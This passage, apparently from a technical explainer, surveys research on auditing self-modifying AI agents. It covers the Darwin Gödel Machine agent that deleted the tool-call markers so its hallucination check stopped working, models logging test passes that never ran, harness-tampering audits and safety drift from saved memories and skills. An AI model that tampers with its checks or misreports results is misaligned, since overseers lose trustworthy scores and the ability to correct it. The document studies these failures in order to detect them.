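A rollback changes only the agent, so any standing orders at the bank continue. The usual remedy is a compensating action, such as cancelling the orders and asking the suppliers to return the money. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes defining a compensating action in advance for every action with outside effects, but acknowledges that some have none. For example, an agent can't unsend an email or make someone forget a supplier's leaked bank details.

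A rollback can also make an agent repeat an action it has already completed. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in all ten trials where the agent was restored to an earlier point, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. The restored agent has no memory of the action, so the owner should keep the list of completed payments in the protected layer, where a rollback can't change it. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) offer any way to roll back an agent's state.

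The record can at least limit the search for damage. Once the owner knows that d_54 removed the account number, and has checked that no earlier version left it out, the clerk only needs to recheck payments approved since that change, comparing each account number with the one on the invoice.

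## Audits of recorded self-modification runs

Several research teams have examined the records of real self-modifying agents. In the best-documented case, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) produced an agent that got a perfect score without solving the problem the score was supposed to measure.

### The missing markers

The language model in the DGM's agents sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. This tended to happen when its input was very long. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although none had run. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such false logs became part of the agent's later input. The agent then carried on as if its code had passed.

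To see whether the DGM could fix this, Zhang and colleagues ran it with a different score. The harness wrote markers into the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call without making one. An agent could earn up to one point per task for avoiding invented calls. If it invented none, it could earn up to one more for using tools every time it called the model. Its final score was the average over three tasks. The agents couldn't see the checking functions while they edited their code, and they were instructed not to change the markers.

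Among the agents from 150 iterations, Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented calls from the output. Agent 114 scored 2.0 after only two changes. The second removed the markers, so the check no longer worked, and the model could still invent tool results.

The edit looks like routine tidying. The old code logged a tool's name, input and result under three markers. The new code logs the same three items as one structured record, and a comment describes this as a replacement for "text markers". Someone who read only the final code would see a sensible logging routine and might never ask what it replaced. The recorded change shows the deleted lines directly above their replacement.

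Sakana AI credits the lineage of changes with exposing the edit. Running the same scorer on the final version would have produced another perfect score. Separately checking whether the tools ran could have revealed the problem without any record of changes, but someone would first have had to distrust the score. Hiding the checking functions from agents made them cheat less often, but this agent could still edit the log.

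### Classifying harness tampering

In the preprint *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the published records of five systems for "harness tampering". They use the term for a change that makes a version look better without making it more capable, or that breaks a rule about matters such as access or the origin of results. In their opening example, two lines in a large and mostly harmless change replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the harness saves it.

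They classify each case in two ways. The first is by the operation that goes wrong:

- **Execution** sets up and runs a version.
- **Evaluation** turns its outputs into scores.
- **Selection** decides which versions to keep.
- **Recording** stores versions, results and decisions.
- **Propagation** passes versions, memory or records on to later iterations.

The second is by the obligation that the edit breaks. The examples in the table are hypothetical edits to the payment agent.

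| Obligation | What must be true | Edit that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the claim based on it | Test only clean scans, but report the result as accuracy on all invoices |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | Save an accuracy of 100% whatever the test result |
| Procedural integrity | A calculation or decision follows the set procedure | Install a new reader before its tests finish |
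| Authorization and access | Actions stay within permitted limits | Open the held-out invoices |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | A protected object keeps its required contents | Change the answers stored with the test invoices |
| Provenance | An item carries the correct source and version | File v_40's score under v_41 |
| Completeness | Every required item is present | Drop the 20 hardest invoices from the test |

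The two lines that overwrite the accuracy are a failure of both recording and representational fidelity. These classifications do not depend on the agent's intent or on whether the edit raised its score, so a programming mistake can also count as tampering.

### Testing the auditors

Nobody has a list of all the tampering in a real run, so Wang and colleagues planted some. They took recorded changes from the DGM, its successor HyperAgents, and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows. A language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, then inserted one to five pairs of edits into each change. Both edits in a pair go in the same place and seem to serve the same purpose, but only one breaks an obligation. For the payment agent, one edit might save the measured accuracy and the other a fixed 100%. Since Sol wrote both, an auditor can't tell them apart by recognising Sol's style.

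The auditors were mostly language models and had two tasks. In classification (1,765 samples), the auditor had to judge particular lines. In localisation (1,801 samples), it had to find the tampered lines itself. The table shows some of the results.

| Auditor | Correct when shown the lines | Tampered edits found | Benign edits wrongly flagged | Cost of localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | none |
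| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.7% | 48.2% | 35.2% | $4 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained on planted edits | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |

Claude Opus 5 did best at classification, with 90.4% of its verdicts correct. Training the small Qwen model raised the share of tampered edits it found from 48% to 83%, but the trained model also flagged 81% of the benign ones. Wang and colleagues suggest using it for a first screening, but it would clear fewer than one benign edit in five, so it wouldn't save much reading.

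A cheap auditor such as Luna could still be useful. Suppose the payment agent's record has 300 changes of one edit each, and five have been tampered with. At the measured rates, Luna would flag about four of the five and 19 of the others. The owner would read 23 changes instead of 300 and find most of the tampering, though only about one flag in six would be correct. Gemini would probably find only one of the five, but each of its flags would be more likely to be correct, because it flagged tampered edits roughly 100 times as often as benign ones, compared with 12 times for Luna.

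The auditors were worse at identifying what was wrong with tampered edits than at finding them. Luna correctly identified the operation for about 54% of the tampered edits it found, and the obligation for about 61%.

All these figures come from planted edits. Sol based the edits on real examples that people had found by hand, but tampering in a real run may look different. Luna belongs to the same family of models as Sol, so both may also treat the same kinds of edits as tampering. In a real run, Luna has to judge an edit without the kind of harmless alternative that made DoppelVet's judges more accurate.

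### What the auditor flagged in five systems

Wang and colleagues chose Luna to audit the real records because of its low cost, and had it examine each iteration once. They included only the main runs from each system's original paper, so they probably left out the experiment with the markers. Besides the DGM, HyperAgents and AFlow, they audited ADAS, which writes new agent designs as code, and ScientistOne, an automated research system. ScientistOne's agents edit their workspaces and shared settings, but the system doesn't rewrite its own harness.

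| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Total findings | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 145 | unknown |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 21 | 0.3 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 166 | 3.5 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 425 | 5.2 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 17 | 1.0 |

These are raw counts of Luna's flags, some of which must be wrong. If Luna has a 6.3% chance of wrongly flagging each benign edit, independently of the others, then a change with m benign edits and no tampering gets at least one flag with probability 1 − 0.937^m.

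| Benign edits in the change | Chance of a false finding | Average number of false findings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 48% | 0.63 |
| 15 | 62% | 0.95 |
| 20 | 73% | 1.26 |

A system that never tampered could therefore match AFlow's rate with three edits per change, the DGM's with 15, and HyperAgents' with 20 or 21. Changes to an agent's code can easily be that large, so the differences between the systems may partly reflect the size of their changes.

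Luna also misses a quarter of tampered edits, which lowers the number of findings. With t tampered edits and m benign ones per change, the average number of findings per change should be 0.749t + 0.063m. The DGM's average is 1.18, which would imply about 0.7 tampered edits per change if there were ten benign ones, and none if there were 19.

Random false alarms don't fully explain the findings. HyperAgents averages 0.94 findings per iteration, and if they fell at random, about 39% of iterations would have none, but only 26% do. Luna may tend to report one problem per change even when there is none, or the changes may really contain about one problem each. The true false-alarm rate could also be lower than 6.3%, because the planted benign edits are in places where tampering would be plausible, and most ordinary edits probably look less suspicious.

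Reading the flagged edits would settle much of this. Wang and colleagues manually inspected a subset of the planted edits for quality, and a sample of Luna's findings to see whether its performance carried over to naturally occurring changes. They leave the details to a supplement, and the rates in their results still come from Luna. The audit is good evidence that many iterations deserve a closer look, but it doesn't establish that 63.1% of the DGM's iterations contain tampering.

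Zhang and colleagues had reviewed the DGM's changes themselves and reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. Both accounts can be right, since the audit counts broken obligations regardless of intent. The DGM's best agent also did better on a benchmark it had never trained on, so the findings don't show that its progress was an illusion. Luna placed 59% of the HyperAgents findings in evaluation, but the official evaluation in the main HyperAgents experiments was outside the agent's control, so an edit to evaluation code inside the agent need not have changed any official score.

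### Findings that stay in the lineage

Wang and colleagues also traced the ancestry of the best agent at each iteration and counted the findings still active in its code. The final best agents carried an average of 3.5 findings in the DGM and 5.2 in HyperAgents. Some of these findings entered during the first ten iterations and stayed through runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Wang and colleagues couldn't trace ancestry in ADAS because its published materials don't contain enough information to reconstruct the lineage. A hash chain that recorded each version's parent would have preserved the lineage.

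The growing count doesn't show that later versions behave worse. Benign edits that Luna wrongly flags also stay in the code, so false findings accumulate just as real ones do. AFlow's runs had at most 20 iterations, which gave both less time to accumulate.

The lineage still helps auditors decide what to read first, because a real fault from iteration 5 may have affected the scores, records or choices behind dozens of later versions. A test of the final version might catch the fault, but it wouldn't show how long the fault had been there or which earlier results to distrust. In the payment agent, an auditor who found a tampered accuracy score at v_5 would want to recheck every later comparison that relied on it.

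### Drift from harmless experience

An agent can also become less safe without any edit that looks like tampering. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that saved written lessons from harmless tasks and used them in later ones. Its language model, Qwen3-32B, stayed the same. The agent worked for more than 800 steps in WebArena, a set of realistic websites, and the researchers gave it separate safety tests at intervals. Its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which it behaved unsafely, rose from about 52% to over 55%.

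The change of three percentage points is small. If the tests used all 657 web cases, it amounts to about 20 cases, and random variation in the agent's answers could account for much of that. The agent never returned to its starting level, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but this was one run with one model.

The shorter experiments are more convincing. Zhao and colleagues tested seven language models on three safety benchmarks, before and after giving them lessons from harmless tasks. The attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 points. To check whether longer inputs were the cause, they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. On one benchmark, the rate for GPT-4o was 37% without either, 51% with the lessons and 38% with the extra instructions.

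Most of the lessons describe how to complete a task, and very few describe when to refuse one. Using more lessons at once made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless by itself. Adding examples of refusals to the memory reduced the danger, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

The agent in the long run had only about 20 more failures over 800 steps, a drift too slow to be caught by a gate that compares each version only with the previous one. Testing only the final version would reveal its attack success rate of 55%, but testing earlier versions as well would show that the rate had risen and when. Zhao and colleagues ran the safety tests every 20 steps in a household simulation, and most of the rise came early, so an auditor of that simulation would start with the earliest notes.

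### Misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-modification with unintended harmful results, and looked for it in agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflows.

To study changes to weights, researchers used a system in which a model writes its own coding problems and learns by solving them. They trained two small models this way for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell gradually in both models, even though the training was only about code.

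The change from memory was much larger. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench Verified for three rounds and saved summaries of its strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its input, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The weights did not change, so testing the language model without the agent's memory would still have given a refusal rate of about 99%. A test of the final version therefore has to load everything the agent has saved.

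Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models memories of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one example, a service agent whose refunds had earned good feedback began offering them to customers who hadn't asked. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put past success ahead of the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the memories by hand for the main test, so the test shows how agents use such memories but not how often agents would write them themselves.

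Agents that built their own tools created and reused tools with possible vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. They also failed to reject nearly 93% of malicious external tools. A vulnerable tool can work well in an ordinary test of the agent's final version. The modification history shows when the agent added the tool and, if it came from a public website, where the agent got it.

### Unsafe skills that no task has triggered

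A harmful change may have no effect until a particular task triggers it. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable skills. If an agent completes an unsafe task, it may save the unsafe procedure inside an otherwise useful skill. The agent can then repeat the harm during a later harmless task, even though the original unsafe instruction is gone.

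For an unsafe procedure to cause harm in a later session, the agent has to write it into a skill, retrieve the skill and follow it. Mao and colleagues tested each step separately by clearing the task session but keeping the skills. They tried 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, and 15 went on to cause harm in the new session. Testing only for harm in that session would have missed the other six, but reading their saved skills could have revealed the unsafe procedures.

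Checking each skill both when an agent wrote it and when the agent retrieved it for a later task reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. The agents' performance on harmless tasks during learning changed by at most 0.4 points. The second check is useful because a procedure that was safe in its original task may be unsafe in another.

### Testing the same ability at every checkpoint

An agent's overall score can rise while it loses something it used to do well. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoPathBench, a benchmark that tests for such losses in simulated trading. The language model stays fixed, and the agent has five opportunities to update its memories or skills. EvoPathBench saves a copy of the agent before the first opportunity and after each one, then evaluates all six copies on tasks that the agent can't learn from.

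In one part, the agent learns to trade in one type of market and is then given three learning tasks in other types. The table compares its score in the first market before and after those three tasks. The baseline never updates anything. SkillOpt and SkillBoost are methods for revising written skills.

| Method | Runs in which the score fell | Average fall in those runs | Average fall in the worst 10% of runs |
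|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.6% | 3.1 | 7.5 |
| SkillOpt | 20.8% | 5.6 | 12.7 |
| SkillBoost | 21.3% | 3.4 | 5.8 |

The baseline can't forget anything, so drops in its score must be random variation. SkillOpt's score dropped slightly less often, but its drops were much larger. An average over all runs would hide this, and testing only the final version would show a low score but not that the agent had once done better. SkillBoost had the best overall results on new tasks, though it comes from the same researchers as the benchmark.

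EvoPathBench can also switch off the saved skills during a test. If the score stays the same, the recorded updates probably didn't cause the improvement. SkillBoost's advantage on new tasks mostly disappeared without its skills, whereas switching off SkillOpt's skills made almost no difference on average.

Lin and colleagues then compared two rules for accepting updates. The open rule had no safeguards, while the safeguarded rule required an improvement on earlier cases and checked that nothing had become worse. "Harmful" here means lowering the trading score on unseen tasks and does not refer to safety.

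| Measure | Open rule | Safeguarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that improved the score on unseen tasks | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between the agent's own tests and the unseen tasks | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the number of harmful updates, but they also rejected many good ones. The agent's own tests were no better than before at predicting performance on unseen tasks, and about 70% of accepted updates still brought no improvement. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards help mainly because they accept fewer updates.

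To find out whether the gate is too strict, the payment agent's owner needs a record that includes rejected candidates, so that someone can test them later on fresh invoices. An improvement that the gate rejected won't show up in tests of the final version or in a record of only the accepted changes.
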